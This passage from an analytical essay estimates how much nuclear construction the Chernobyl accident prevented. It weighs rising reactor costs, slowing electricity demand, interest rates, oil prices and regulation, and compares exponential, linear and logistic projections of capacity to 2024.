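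The lowest figure assumes that the 42% fall between 1976–80 and 1981–85 repeats in every later five-year period. That gives starts of 8.5, 4.9, 2.8 and 1.6 GW a year, fairly close to the actual 6.7, 2.0, 3.4 and 1.8. A forecaster might have made the same projection in 1985, but two periods are weak evidence of a trend, and starts could have levelled off in the late 1980s without the accident.

A 90% cut is not believable as an effect on capacity, because it implies that builders would otherwise have started 35 GW a year for two decades. That is more than they averaged in 1973–77, the peak of the boom.

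Makarin and colleagues convert their simplest coefficient into 389 missing plants over 38 years, which is close to the result of assuming that construction starts stayed constant. If builders had continued starting reactors at the 1981–85 rate through 2024 and finished every one, they would have added about 360 GW more capacity than they actually began building. Attributing all of that shortfall to Chernobyl requires assuming that the long decline in starts would have ended in 1986 without the accident.

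The studies support a loss of between 20 and 190 GW of construction starts in the twenty years after the accident. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Csereklyei's estimate shrinks when she allows for a decline with other causes, and because the largest nuclear country was already starting no new reactors. The total loss also includes some of the reactors that were already under construction in 1986 and were finished very late or never.

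## Costs, electricity demand and fuel prices as causes of the slowdown

Annual reactor construction starts fell by 63% between 1976 and 1985, before the Chernobyl accident. Economic changes explain much of that fall, but they came at different times. The table compares their dates with the worldwide rate of construction starts.

| Change | When | World construction starts at the time (GW a year) |
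| --- | --- | --- |
| American building costs start to climb | reactors begun from about 1968 | 17, and rising |
| Growth in electricity demand slows in rich countries | after 1973 | 26, near the peak |
| American utilities cancel more than 100 planned reactors | 1972–84 | 26, falling to 15 |
| Real interest rates become high | after 1981 | 15 |
| Oil prices collapse | winter of 1985–86 | 15 |
| Governments open electricity markets to competition | from about 1990 | 2 |

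For most of a decade, American reactors became more expensive while builders kept starting more of them. An explanation of the slowdown based on costs has to account for the delay between the rise in costs and utilities' loss of interest.

### American costs before Three Mile Island

The usual measure of construction cost is the overnight cost, which leaves out interest during construction, as if the plant were built in one night. At $1,000 per kilowatt, a 1 GW reactor has an overnight cost of $1 billion.

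Koomey and Hultman (2007) calculated the costs of 99 American reactors in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*. They found that the overnight cost rose from about $1,064 to more than $4,747 per kilowatt, in 2004 dollars, according to *Perspectives on nuclear power* by Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues. Average building times rose from seven years for projects begun in the late 1960s to more than twelve for those begun in the late 1970s. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives a ninefold rise in cost over roughly the same period. The estimates probably differ because the sources start and end with different reactors, and those of the mid-1960s were unusually cheap.

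The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* compared utilities' cost estimates at the start of construction with what they finally paid, using overnight costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt.

| Construction start | Reactors | Expected cost | Final cost | Expected months | Actual months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
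| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

Expected costs rose by a factor of 2.7, even though all the estimates date from before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Reactors begun in 1968–69 took 107 months on average, so most were complete by 1978, and their final costs were 70% higher than those of reactors begun two years earlier. Final costs for the later groups include money that utilities spent after the accident. The lower cost in the last row is probably misleading, because the sample covers only reactors due to operate by the end of 1986 and so omits the slowest projects of 1976–77, which were probably also the most expensive.

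Utilities that began building reactors in 1974–75 expected to pay $615 per kilowatt, but the final cost was $2,346. Their estimate was almost exactly what reactors begun in 1966–67 and finished around 1974 had cost, so utilities seem to have judged new projects by ones begun about eight years earlier. By the time they could see what the later reactors would cost, they had already begun building a record number in 1976.

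More than five years before Chernobyl, NRRI (1980), a research institute for American utility regulators, gave rising costs as the reason for declining interest in nuclear power. It reported that the cost of nuclear plants had risen by nearly 18% a year over the previous decade. The cost of coal plants had almost doubled in eight years, a rise of about 9% a year.

### Learning rates before and after about 1970

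In many industries, unit costs fall as producers gain experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, estimated it for seven countries by fitting this curve to overnight costs:

cost = a × Q^b

learning rate = 1 − 2^b

Q is the cumulative capacity of all reactors whose construction had started worldwide, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For early American reactors b is about −0.377, so the cost fell by 23% with each doubling of Q (2^−0.377 ≈ 0.77).

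Lang's fitted American cost was about $980 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, when cumulative world starts reached 32 GW in the late 1960s. If each doubling had continued to cut the cost by 23%, four more doublings, to about 500 GW, would have reduced it to about $350. Instead the learning rate became −94%, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 1.94. At that rate, two doublings, to 128 GW, would raise it to about $3,700.

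| Country | Learning rate before the reversal | Learning rate after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| South Korea | – | 33% |

The reversal came first in the United States, then in Canada and Europe, and last in Japan and India, at about 100 GW of cumulative starts, a level reached around 1970. Lang notes that starts stopped accelerating in 1976, five to ten years after costs began to rise, which fits the delay in the American estimates. He doesn't investigate why costs reversed.

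These rates describe past costs but are a poor basis for projecting future ones. Lang extrapolates the early American rate to 2015 and gets $349 per kilowatt. AI Impacts lists US government estimates of about $1,200 per kilowatt for a gas-fired plant and $4,074 for a coal-fired one. A nuclear plant needs a reactor as well as a steam turbine, generator and cooling system much like a coal plant's, so it could hardly cost less than a tenth as much. The early decline in costs would therefore have had to slow down even if nothing had gone wrong.

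The results also depend on using world capacity for Q. Measured against each country's own cumulative capacity, South Korea's learning rate falls from 33% to 12%, and France's improves from −28% to −10%. World capacity doubled only a little more than twice while South Korea was building, so the drop in Korean costs per doubling is large.

### France and the other countries

Costs also rose in France, even though it avoided many of the American difficulties. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors of a few standard designs under stable regulation. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimated that the cost per kilowatt, after inflation, was 3.4 times as high for the last reactors as for the first.

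The French government had published only yearly spending totals, so Grubler inferred the cost of a typical reactor. He spread each year's spending over the reactors then under construction, assuming that spending on each rose to a peak and then declined. His best estimate, in 1998 francs per kilowatt, is about 4,200 in 1974, 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the final series of four reactors. Other plausible assumptions about the spending pattern gave nearly the same overall increase. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last.

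In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler calls this "negative learning by doing" and attributes it largely to choices made within the French nuclear industry. EDF began with a proven American design, then moved to larger reactors and replaced more and more of the design with French components. More complicated sites and longer construction cancelled out any savings from size. The final series, which was entirely French, was the most troublesome, and construction of its first reactor began in 1984, two years before Chernobyl.

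In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus objected that most research on costs covered only the United States and France. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and Lang later used their data. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell continuously in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank.

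Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argued that the data did not support this conclusion. The early cost declines came mostly from demonstration reactors, many of them only tens of megawatts, and from American reactors that suppliers had sold as finished plants under "turnkey" contracts. Neither group is much of a guide to the cost of building a 1,000 MW reactor after 1970. In the later period costs rose in every country except South Korea, and the Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also thought a single global learning rate was misleading because each country builds its plants on site, under its own institutions.

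Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, found other problems with the Korean evidence. The number of Korean reactors varies between 24 and 28 within Lovering and colleagues' paper, which suggests that some costs were estimates for unfinished reactors. Korean costs fell by half, but only to about $2,000 per kilowatt, which was at the upper end of the typical range for reactors begun elsewhere in the 1970s.

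The two sides disagree about whether rising costs are inevitable, but much less about how costs changed. Even in Lovering and colleagues' data, costs rose after about 1970 in six of the seven countries, including all the largest Western programmes. South Korea is weak evidence that such increases can be avoided.

### Slower growth in demand

Electricity consumption in rich countries grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) attributes this to the price of electricity, which stopped falling after decades of decline. Expensive reactors may have contributed by raising prices, since American utilities passed their cost on to customers.

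A modest change in the growth of electricity demand has a large effect on construction, because utilities build new plants mainly to meet the increase in demand. Suppose a grid needs 100 GW. If demand grows by 7% a year, roughly the American rate before 1973, the grid needs 97 GW more after ten years. At 2.5%, closer to the rate afterwards, it needs only 28 GW more. The need for additional plants falls by 71%, even though demand is still growing.

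The effect on new orders is even greater, because utilities must order large plants about a decade ahead. If they had already ordered the full 97 GW when growth slowed to 2.5%, those plants would cover growth in demand for the next 27 years. Utilities could then stop ordering plants, and even cancel some existing orders, without running short. They would still need to build some plants to replace old ones, but most power stations in the 1970s were fairly new.

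American utilities did roughly this. Weibezahn and colleagues count more than 100 planned reactors that utilities cancelled between 1972 and 1984, many of them before Three Mile Island. Many existed only on paper, but others were already under construction. Utilities later abandoned at least nine of the American reactors begun in the record year of 1976, totalling about 11 GW. They cancelled eight of these between 1981 and 1984.

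France had the same problem but responded later. In 1973, planners expected the country to use 400 TWh in 1985, but it used about 300. According to Grubler, EDF kept ordering five or six reactors a year through the late 1970s, although demand was already slackening. By 1981 the reactors under construction were going to produce more power than the country needed, and EDF's debt had passed 100 billion francs. Orders then slowed abruptly.

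Slower growth in electricity demand helps to explain why utilities built fewer plants, but it can't be the whole explanation for the nuclear slowdown, because it reduces the need for coal and gas plants too. The world kept building those, and nuclear power's share of electricity eventually fell. Costs help to explain why so few of the new plants were nuclear. Uncertainty about future demand also makes a plant that takes twelve years to build a riskier choice than one that takes four.

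### Interest rates

Leaving interest out of the overnight cost makes reactors easier to compare, but utilities still have to pay that interest. Koomey et al. and Gilbert et al. both consider this omission the main flaw in Lovering et al.'s study. According to Gilbert et al., Lovering et al. put interest at an average of 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor.

Interest depends on both the rate and the building time. If a utility borrows equal amounts at the end of each year and repays nothing until the reactor is complete, the total cost is:

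total cost = overnight cost × ((1 + r)^N − 1) / (r × N)

Here r is the interest rate and N the number of years. At 5%, a six-year project costs 13% more than its overnight cost and a twelve-year project 33% more. At 10%, the figures are 29% and 78%. A delay therefore adds much more to the cost when interest rates are high.

The timing suggests that high interest rates prolonged the decline but did not start it. Weibezahn and colleagues date the rise in real interest rates (rates minus inflation) to the late 1970s. But the Energy Information Administration, which calculated financing charges for individual reactors, found that the real rate was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981 and became high only after that. Borrowing was still fairly cheap in real terms when construction starts dropped sharply in 1977. High rates mainly affected reactors that were begun in the mid-1970s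 and still unfinished, and they probably contributed to the cancellations of the early 1980s.

Even over the whole period, interest accounted for the smaller part of the rise in costs. American reactors begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt, including interest and in 1982 dollars, and those begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100. The Energy Information Administration attributes three quarters of the increase to the land, labour, materials and equipment used for each kilowatt of capacity.

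### Oil prices in 1986 and competitive markets afterwards

Crude oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel in November 1985 to less than half that by the end of March 1986, after Saudi Arabia stopped restricting its output to support the price. Gas prices followed in many countries, because contracts tied them to oil. Cheap fuel weakens the case for reactors, since fuel makes up much of the cost of electricity from oil or gas but little of the cost of nuclear electricity.

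Most of the fall in oil prices came just before the Chernobyl accident, so comparing the years before and after 1986 cannot separate their effects. Earlier price changes suggest that oil prices had a limited effect on nuclear construction. The steep rise in 1979 and 1980 should have encouraged building, but construction starts fell further in the early 1980s. Three Mile Island may have offset some of the encouragement. Cheap oil and gas more plausibly discouraged a recovery in the late 1980s and 1990s than caused the original decline.

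Market liberalisation came later still. Before it, a utility with a regional or national monopoly could usually recover the cost of a new plant from its customers, even if the plant went over budget. Britain broke up and sold most of its state electricity industry from 1990, and other countries later opened their markets to competition. Weibezahn and colleagues argue that liberalisation moved construction risk from customers to investors, who were reluctant to accept it. Construction starts worldwide had already fallen to about 2 GW a year by then, so liberalisation can help to explain only why they stayed low.

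### Regulation, management and design

The best-known explanation for rising costs blames regulators. Crawford (2021), in *Why has nuclear power been a flop?*, summarises the engineer Jack Devanney's case, from a book of nearly the same name. American regulators assume that any dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer, and they require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Devanney considers the assumption wrong and the requirement open-ended, because if a cheaper design leaves money to spare, regulators can decide that more protection has become reasonable.

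According to Devanney, the oil crisis made this worse. High fuel prices let utilities afford expensive reactors, and in their hurry to get permits they stopped resisting new rules. When coal became cheaper again, the rules stayed. Regulators also applied them to plants already under construction. In 1974, government auditors found 23 changes at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee that required builders to tear out and rebuild a structure or component, or add something new. The plant was supposed to open in 1973 and cost $300 million, but it opened in 1981 and cost $1,700 million. Some of that increase is inflation, since American consumer prices in 1981 were about 2.6 times their level in 1968, when construction began.

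This account explains why nuclear power could not become much cheaper than coal. It explains less convincingly why nuclear costs kept rising far above the cost of coal, since a regulator who demanded whatever utilities could afford would have had to stop near that level.

Management greatly affected construction costs, even under the same federal rules. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities managing their own construction built reactors about 35% more cheaply than those that hired outside managers. Their costs also fell with experience, while costs under outside managers did not. Utilities confident enough to manage their own projects may have been more capable to begin with, so self-management probably doesn't explain the whole 35%. According to the Breakthrough Institute, St Lucie-2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars,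 even though it was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident.

Utilities and suppliers also made reactors harder to build. The Energy Information Administration estimated that a 25% larger reactor would cost 12% less per kilowatt if it took no longer to build. In practice it took 18% longer, and the longer schedule was associated with a 22% higher cost, which more than cancelled the saving. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* adds that competing suppliers offered a growing variety of designs, which regulators had to review one by one, so some licensing delays originated with the industry.

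Lost skills also contributed to the slowdown, but they can't have started it. Scientific American points out that when companies build fewer reactors, fewer workers know how to build them, and inexperienced workers make mistakes that cause expensive delays. This helps explain why reactors in Europe and North America remained expensive after construction there almost stopped.

The Energy Information Administration tried to separate the effects of regulation and management but could not. It had no direct measure of regulation, so it used the date construction started instead, which also reflects everything else that changed over time. The two causes are also connected, because a slow project faces more new rules before it is finished. Regulation was probably a major cause of American costs, especially when rules changed during construction, but French costs more than tripled without the American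 system. For judging the effect of Chernobyl, the timing matters more than how blame is divided, since Devanney's main examples come from the 1970s, before the accident.

### How accidents raise costs

Rising costs were partly a result of accidents. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required new equipment and procedures. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and the cost of those reactors rose sharply. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that they took roughly 13 to 17 years to build, with overnight costs reaching nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, and add that overnight costs understate the effect because they exclude the extra interest from longer construction.

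Suppose new safety rules prompted by the accident add 20% to the overnight cost of a reactor and lengthen construction from eight years to twelve. With interest at 10%, the formula above gives a total cost about 50% higher. If the utility then cancels the project, its accounts will show a cost overrun and high interest charges, although the accident caused both.

This makes statistical estimates of an accident's effect hard to interpret. An estimate that controls for construction costs leaves out any effect the accident had by raising them. If the estimate ignores costs, it may attribute to the accident a slowdown caused by cost increases that would have happened anyway. Better data on construction starts would not solve this problem, because the solution requires knowing what costs would have been without the accident.

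Chernobyl probably raised Western construction costs less than Three Mile Island did. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that Western utilities did not build, and American utilities had already finished or cancelled most of their projects. Grubler estimates that French construction costs rose about 5% a year in the decade to 1984 and about 6% a year from 1984 to 1990. If the accident raised French costs in the first few years afterwards, the effect was small.

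## Exponential, linear and S-shaped projections of the growth before 1986

Estimates of how much coal and gas the unbuilt reactors would have replaced depend mostly on the curve used to extend the growth before 1986. If nuclear capacity had kept growing at its average percentage rate from 1978 to 1985, reactors could have replaced every coal, oil and gas power station by about 2005. Nuclear power would have replaced about an eighth of fossil generation by 2024 if utilities had added reactors only as fast as builders were starting them just before the accident.

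### Three forms of growth

In the formulas below, C₀ is capacity at the start and C(t) is capacity after t years, except in the logistic formula, where t is the calendar year.

exponential: C(t) = C₀ × e^(g × t)

linear: C(t) = C₀ + a × t

logistic: C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − m) / τ))

The exponential formula uses a continuous growth rate, g = ln(1 + r), which is slightly lower than the yearly growth rate r. For example, growth of 11.6% a year gives g = 0.110. The linear formula adds the same number of gigawatts, a, every year. In the logistic formula, K is the ceiling and m is the year when capacity reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. Capacity takes about 4.4 × τ years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, where τ is the time constant.

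Over a few years the curves are hard to tell apart. Starting from 250 GW, growth of 12% a year and growth of 30 GW a year both give 280 GW after one year, and they differ by 11 GW after three. After 39 years, the span from 1985 to 2024, exponential growth gives nearly 21,000 GW and linear growth gives 1,420 GW.

### Years until reactors supply 80% of electricity

Nuclear power supplied about 15% of the world's electricity in 1985. A reasonable upper limit for that share is 80%, which leaves 20% for hydropower. Planners in the 1970s had a similar limit in mind. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm reasoned that on cost alone, reactors should take over all round-the-clock generation. Reactors would then make up about 60% of capacity and produce more than 80% of output, with pumped storage and gas turbines meeting peak demand.

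If nuclear output grows at a continuous rate g and electricity demand at a rate d, the time needed to reach a target share follows in a few steps:

nuclear output: N(t) = N₀ × e^(g × t)

demand: D(t) = D₀ × e^(d × t)

nuclear share: s(t) = N(t) / D(t) = s₀ × e^((g − d) × t)

years to the target: t = ln(target share / s₀) / (g − d)

Raising the share from 15% to 80% multiplies it by 5.33, which has a natural logarithm of 1.674. With demand growing at 3% a year, d is 0.030. Actual growth was close to this, averaging 3.1% a year between 1985 and 2024. Nuclear output of 1,400 TWh and a share of 15% imply total generation of about 9,300 TWh in 1985, and the total reached 31,255 TWh in 2024, according to Weibezahn and colleagues.

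The nuclear growth rate is harder to choose because it fell over time. In round numbers, capacity grew about 22% a year from 1970 to 1978, from 20 GW to 100 GW. It then grew 11.6% a year to reach 300 GW in 1988. The higher rate gives 1.674 / (0.199 − 0.030), or about 10 years, and the lower rate gives 1.674 / (0.110 − 0.030), or about 21 years.

The round numbers distort both rates. The table uses the IAEA's yearly capacities instead, and its last column repeats the calculation for primary energy.

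| Period used for the growth rate | Growth (% a year) | Years to 80% of electricity | Date | Years to 90% of primary energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–78 | 26.0 | 8 | 1993 | 14 |
| 1970–85 | 19.2 | 11 | 1996 | 19 |
| 1980–85 | 13.1 | 18 | 2003 | 29 |
| 1978–85 | 11.9 | 20 | 2005 | 32 |
| 1978–88 | 10.6 | 24 | 2009 | 37 |

The rate for 1970–78 is 26% rather than 22%, mainly because capacity in 1970 was 17.6 GW rather than 20 GW. The dataset for Earth Policy Institute's *Plan B 4.0* (2009), compiled from several sources, gives 27.8% for 1970–78, 11.9% for 1978–85 and 10.5% for 1978–88. The growth rate therefore depends far more on the period chosen than on the dataset. A projection of growth without Chernobyl should use a period ending in 1985, since the rate for 1978–88 includes nearly three years of growth after the accident.

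Demand growth matters almost as much. According to Goodman and Krymm, forecasters before the 1973 oil crisis firmly expected electricity consumption in industrial countries to grow by 7–8% a year for the rest of the century. If world demand had grown at 7%, nuclear output growing at 11.9% would have needed 37 years instead of 20 to meet 80% of it. The slow demand growth that led utilities to cancel reactors therefore also shortens the time nuclear power needs in this calculation. A consistent projection would have to lower the growth rates of both demand and nuclear output.

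The formula requires the growth rate of output, but the table uses the growth rate of capacity. The two are equal only if the capacity factor stays constant, and it rose. According to IAEA figures, output grew by 7.3% a year from 1985 to 1990, while capacity grew by 5.3%. Including the improvement in capacity factor that operators achieved by 2006 would make the 80% date about two years earlier.

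A larger problem is the number of reactors this would have taken. At 11.6% a year, capacity would have passed 2,400 GW in 2006, and utilities would have needed to connect about 250 GW that year alone, compared with a record of 31 GW in one year. The faster projection, 22% a year, fails immediately because it would have required 55 GW of additional capacity in 1986, and it was far too late to start building reactors for that year.

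### All primary energy

The same formula applies to primary energy, with a lower starting share and slower growth in demand. At the IAEA's conversion of 0.23 million tonnes of oil per TWh, nuclear output in 1985 was equivalent to about 320 million tonnes of oil. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) fits a logistic curve to world energy consumption since 1860. The curve implies consumption of roughly 7,100 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1985, which puts nuclear power's share at about 4.5%. It rises by almost 2% a year between 1985 and 2018.

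For nuclear power to reach a 90% share, with a tenth left for hydropower and other sources, its share would have had to grow 20-fold. If nuclear power had kept growing at its 1978–85 rate and demand had grown at 2% a year, this would have taken ln 20 / (0.113 − 0.020), or about 32 years, until 2017. The world would then have needed roughly 7,500 GW of reactors at a capacity factor of 80%, about twenty times what it has now.

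Even this is probably too fast. The IAEA's conversion is based on the oil a power station would burn to generate the same electricity. This is appropriate when a reactor replaces a power station, but much less so when electricity replaces fuel directly. One TWh contains as much energy as 0.086 million tonnes of oil, so an ordinary electric heater saves far less oil than the conversion implies. An electric motor that replaces an engine saves more than a heater does, but most vehicles, ships and furnaces had no good electric alternative in the 1980s and 1990s.

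### The percentage rate before the accident

The projected dates vary so much because nuclear power did not grow at a constant percentage rate. The averages below come from the IAEA's year-end capacity figures.

| Period | Growth (% a year) | Capacity added (GW a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960–65 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 1965–70 | 24 | 2.3 |
| 1970–75 | 32 | 10.6 |
| 1975–80 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 1980–85 | 13 | 22.6 |
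| 1985–90 | 5 | 14.5 |

The percentage growth rate fell by more than half around 1975, which is normal as an industry grows out of its early years. Adding 1 GW to a fleet of 3 GW is easier than adding 80 GW to a fleet of 250 GW, although both increases are about a third. Extending the 1970–78 growth rate beyond 1985 therefore assumes that the industry would have returned to a rate it had already fallen below.

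From 1975 to 1985, however, operating capacity grew fairly steadily, at about 13% a year. A forecaster in 1985 who looked only at operating capacity could reasonably have projected exponential growth.

Construction starts in 1982 already looked too low for nuclear capacity to keep growing at 13% a year. At that rate, the world would have needed to add about 52 GW in 1990. Reactors typically took eight years to complete, so builders would have had to start those 52 GW in 1982, but they started only 19 GW that year.

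Builders started 138 GW of reactors from 1978 to 1985. At eight years from construction start to grid connection, these would have come online from 1986 to 1993. Growth of 11.6% a year would have required 352 GW in those years, and even a constant 30 GW a year would have required 240 GW. By April 1986, neither projection was achievable unless builders became much faster.

### The curves carried to 2024

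Extending exponential growth to 2024 gives impossible results. At 11.6% a year, the 250 GW of capacity in 1985 would grow to more than 18,000 GW in 2024. At a capacity factor of 80%, these reactors would produce about 127,000 TWh a year, four times the electricity the world generated in 2024. At 22% a year, capacity would exceed 580,000 GW.

These totals are no use as forecasts, since utilities would stop building long before then for lack of customers. But much slower exponential growth would have been enough to eliminate fossil power. Fossil fuels produced about 61% of the world's electricity in 2024, or 19,000 TWh. Replacing all of it would have taken a nuclear fleet of about 3,100 GW, which the world would have reached with growth of 6.7% a year from 1985, a little over half the rate of 1978–85. With linear growth, reaching the same fleet would have required adding about 74 GW every year,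 more than twice the record for annual grid connections.

Linear projections give much smaller totals. The table compares three, all starting from 250 GW in 1985, on the assumption that each additional TWh from reactors replaces one TWh from fossil fuels.

| Capacity added each year | Basis | Capacity in 2024 (GW) | Output (TWh) | Share of electricity | Fossil generation replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
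| 30 GW | Grid connections in 1984–85 | 1,420 | 9,950 | 32% | 38% |
| 19 GW | Average growth in 1978–85 | 991 | 6,940 | 22% | 22% |
| 13 GW | Construction starts in 1983–85 | 757 | 5,310 | 17% | 13% |
| Actual | – | 377 | 2,778 | 9% | – |

If nuclear capacity had grown by 30 GW a year, reactors would have produced about 7,200 TWh more in 2024 than they did. Coal-fired stations would burn about 2.8 billion tonnes of coal to generate that much, by the IAEA's conversion. The extra nuclear output would have equalled well under half of that year's fossil generation.

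If nuclear capacity had grown by 13 GW a year, it would have done little more than keep up with demand. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity in 2024 would have been about 17%, close to its actual peak in 1996. Fossil fuels would still have supplied more than half.

The choice of inputs for 2024 has little effect on the results. Using a different count of actual nuclear output would change the last column by at most about one percentage point. Replacing the assumed capacity factor of 80% with the 2025 average of 83.7% would raise the 38% to 40%.

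Retirements, which the table leaves out, matter more. By the end of 2024, owners had permanently closed 213 reactors totaling 108 GW, roughly 100 GW of it since 1985. If the same 100 GW had closed anyway, the share of fossil generation replaced would fall from 38% to 34% at 30 GW a year, from 22% to 18% at 19 GW, and from 13% to 10% at 13 GW.

A strict 40-year lifetime would lower the results further, to 30%, 14% and 5%, because all 218 GW operating at the end of 1984 would have closed by the end of 2024. In practice, owners have kept many old reactors running, and 136 GW of today's capacity is more than 40 years old. Some owners closed reactors early for political reasons, but they might not have done so if nuclear power had kept expanding.

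The estimate based on 13 GW a year is slightly too low in one respect, because utilities still had a backlog of reactors from the late 1970s to finish. If they had connected all 138 GW begun from 1978 to 1985 by 1993, and 13 GW a year after that, capacity would have reached about 790 GW in 2024, without subtracting retirements. Reactors would then have replaced about 15% of fossil generation. This is the best-supported linear projection because it uses decisions builders had already made by the time of the accident, but it still assumes that construction starts would have stopped falling in 1985.

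### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling of an S-shaped curve

Over decades, most technologies follow something like an S-shaped curve rather than growing exponentially or linearly. A logistic projection, which has this shape, avoids the implausible totals above. But it requires an assumed maximum capacity, and the growth of nuclear power up to 1985 is consistent with almost any maximum.

Early in a logistic curve, capacity is so far below the ceiling that growth is practically exponential. The ceiling affects the curve only by slowing its percentage growth:

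continuous growth rate = (1 / τ) × (1 − C / K)

The growth rate therefore falls linearly as capacity rises, and reaches zero when C equals K. One can draw this line from the growth rates and average capacities of two periods, and use it to find the ceiling, K.

| Period | Average capacity (GW) | Continuous growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970–75 | 41 | 0.277 |
| 1975–80 | 102 | 0.127 |
| 1980–85 | 184 | 0.123 |

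A line through the growth rates for 1970–75 and 1980–85 reaches zero at about 300 GW. A line through those for 1975–80 and 1980–85 reaches zero at about 2,400 GW. If growth in 1980–85 had been just half a percentage point faster, the second line would not slope down, so it would imply no ceiling. All of these data come from before the accident.

Logistic curves with different ceilings can pass exactly through the actual capacities of 1978 and 1985.

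| Ceiling (GW) | Fastest growth | Capacity in 1975 | In 1980 | In 2000 | In 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 364 | 1982 | 68 | 148 | 357 | 364 |
| 500 | 1985 | 73 | 145 | 464 | 499 |
| 1,000 | 1993 | 77 | 142 | 715 | 985 |
| 3,000 | 2005 | 79 | 140 | 1,046 | 2,712 |
| Actual | – | 70 | 133 | 350 | 377 |

All four curves are within about 15 GW of the actual capacities in 1975 and 1980. The curve with the lowest ceiling, which turned out to be nearly right, is the least accurate for 1980 but the most accurate for 1970. A forecaster's choice would therefore have depended on how much weight to give the industry's first years. By 2024 the highest and lowest curves differ by more than 2,300 GW.

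Modis gives error ranges for logistic forecasts, taken from a simulation study by Debecker and Modis. If the data cover 70% of a logistic curve, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by about ±14%, with 90% confidence. If they cover only 30%, it is uncertain by ±30%, with 95% confidence. These ranges assume that the growth is logistic.

They also require the forecaster to know how much of the curve has already passed, which depends on the ceiling. In 1985, nuclear capacity was 68% of a 364 GW ceiling but only 10% of a 2,400 GW ceiling. Based on these ranges, a forecaster who had guessed the lower ceiling would also have had good reason to feel confident about it.

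### Logistic substitution

One way around this problem is to forecast a technology's share of a market instead of its total size, since a share cannot exceed 100%. Fisher and Pry found in 1971 that when one technology replaces another, its share f often follows a logistic curve:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × (t − m)

Here α is a constant that sets the speed, and m is the year when the share reaches 50%. On a chart with f / (1 − f) on a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line that is easy to extend.

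An S-shaped curve for nuclear power's share of electricity rises more slowly than an exponential, because growth slows as the remaining market shrinks. If the share starts at 15% in 1985 and at first grows at its 1978–85 rate, it reaches 80% after 32 years, in 2017, compared with 20 years under the exponential. Reactors still replace nearly all fossil power by the end of this forecast.

The physicist Cesare Marchetti applied the method to the world's primary energy in 1977. He worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, where Nebojsa Nakicenovic wrote software that extended the method to several competing fuels. In their model, each fuel's share rises along a logistic curve, levels off, and then declines as a newer fuel takes over. The model calculates the share of the fuel that is levelling off by subtracting the other fuels' shares from the total.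 It fitted well with about a century of data for wood, coal, oil and gas.

Marchetti tested the method by fitting its equations to part of the historical data and comparing the results with later years. He concluded that forecasts 50 years ahead might be accurate to within a few percent.

Just before the accident, Marchetti (1985) analysed nuclear power in the same way in *Nuclear Plants and Nuclear Niches*. He found that it was growing at a regular rate despite some ups and downs, and much faster than oil and gas had grown at a similar stage. He attributed the faster growth to reactors being able to use the existing electricity grid, whereas oil and gas had needed new distribution networks. This is a sensible explanation of the early growth, and it also suggests a limit, since the grid carries electricity only to the uses that already need it.

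By then the energy shares were already departing from the model. Marchetti's own chart, updated in 1984, showed the shares of coal and natural gas running flat from about 1975, when the model had coal declining and gas rising. He blamed laws against burning gas in power stations. According to Modis, who supports logistic forecasting, small departures were visible from the mid-1960s, and proponents generally expected them to disappear. The departures grew instead. IIASA published the model unchanged as late as 2002, but Modis concludes that the original model is no longer valid.

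Fisher and Pry had warned that a substitution could stop early if part of the market was closed to the new technology. This is plausible for nuclear power, which had little access to transport or heating. But it cannot explain why nuclear power's share stopped growing within electricity generation, where reactors could compete directly with coal and gas.

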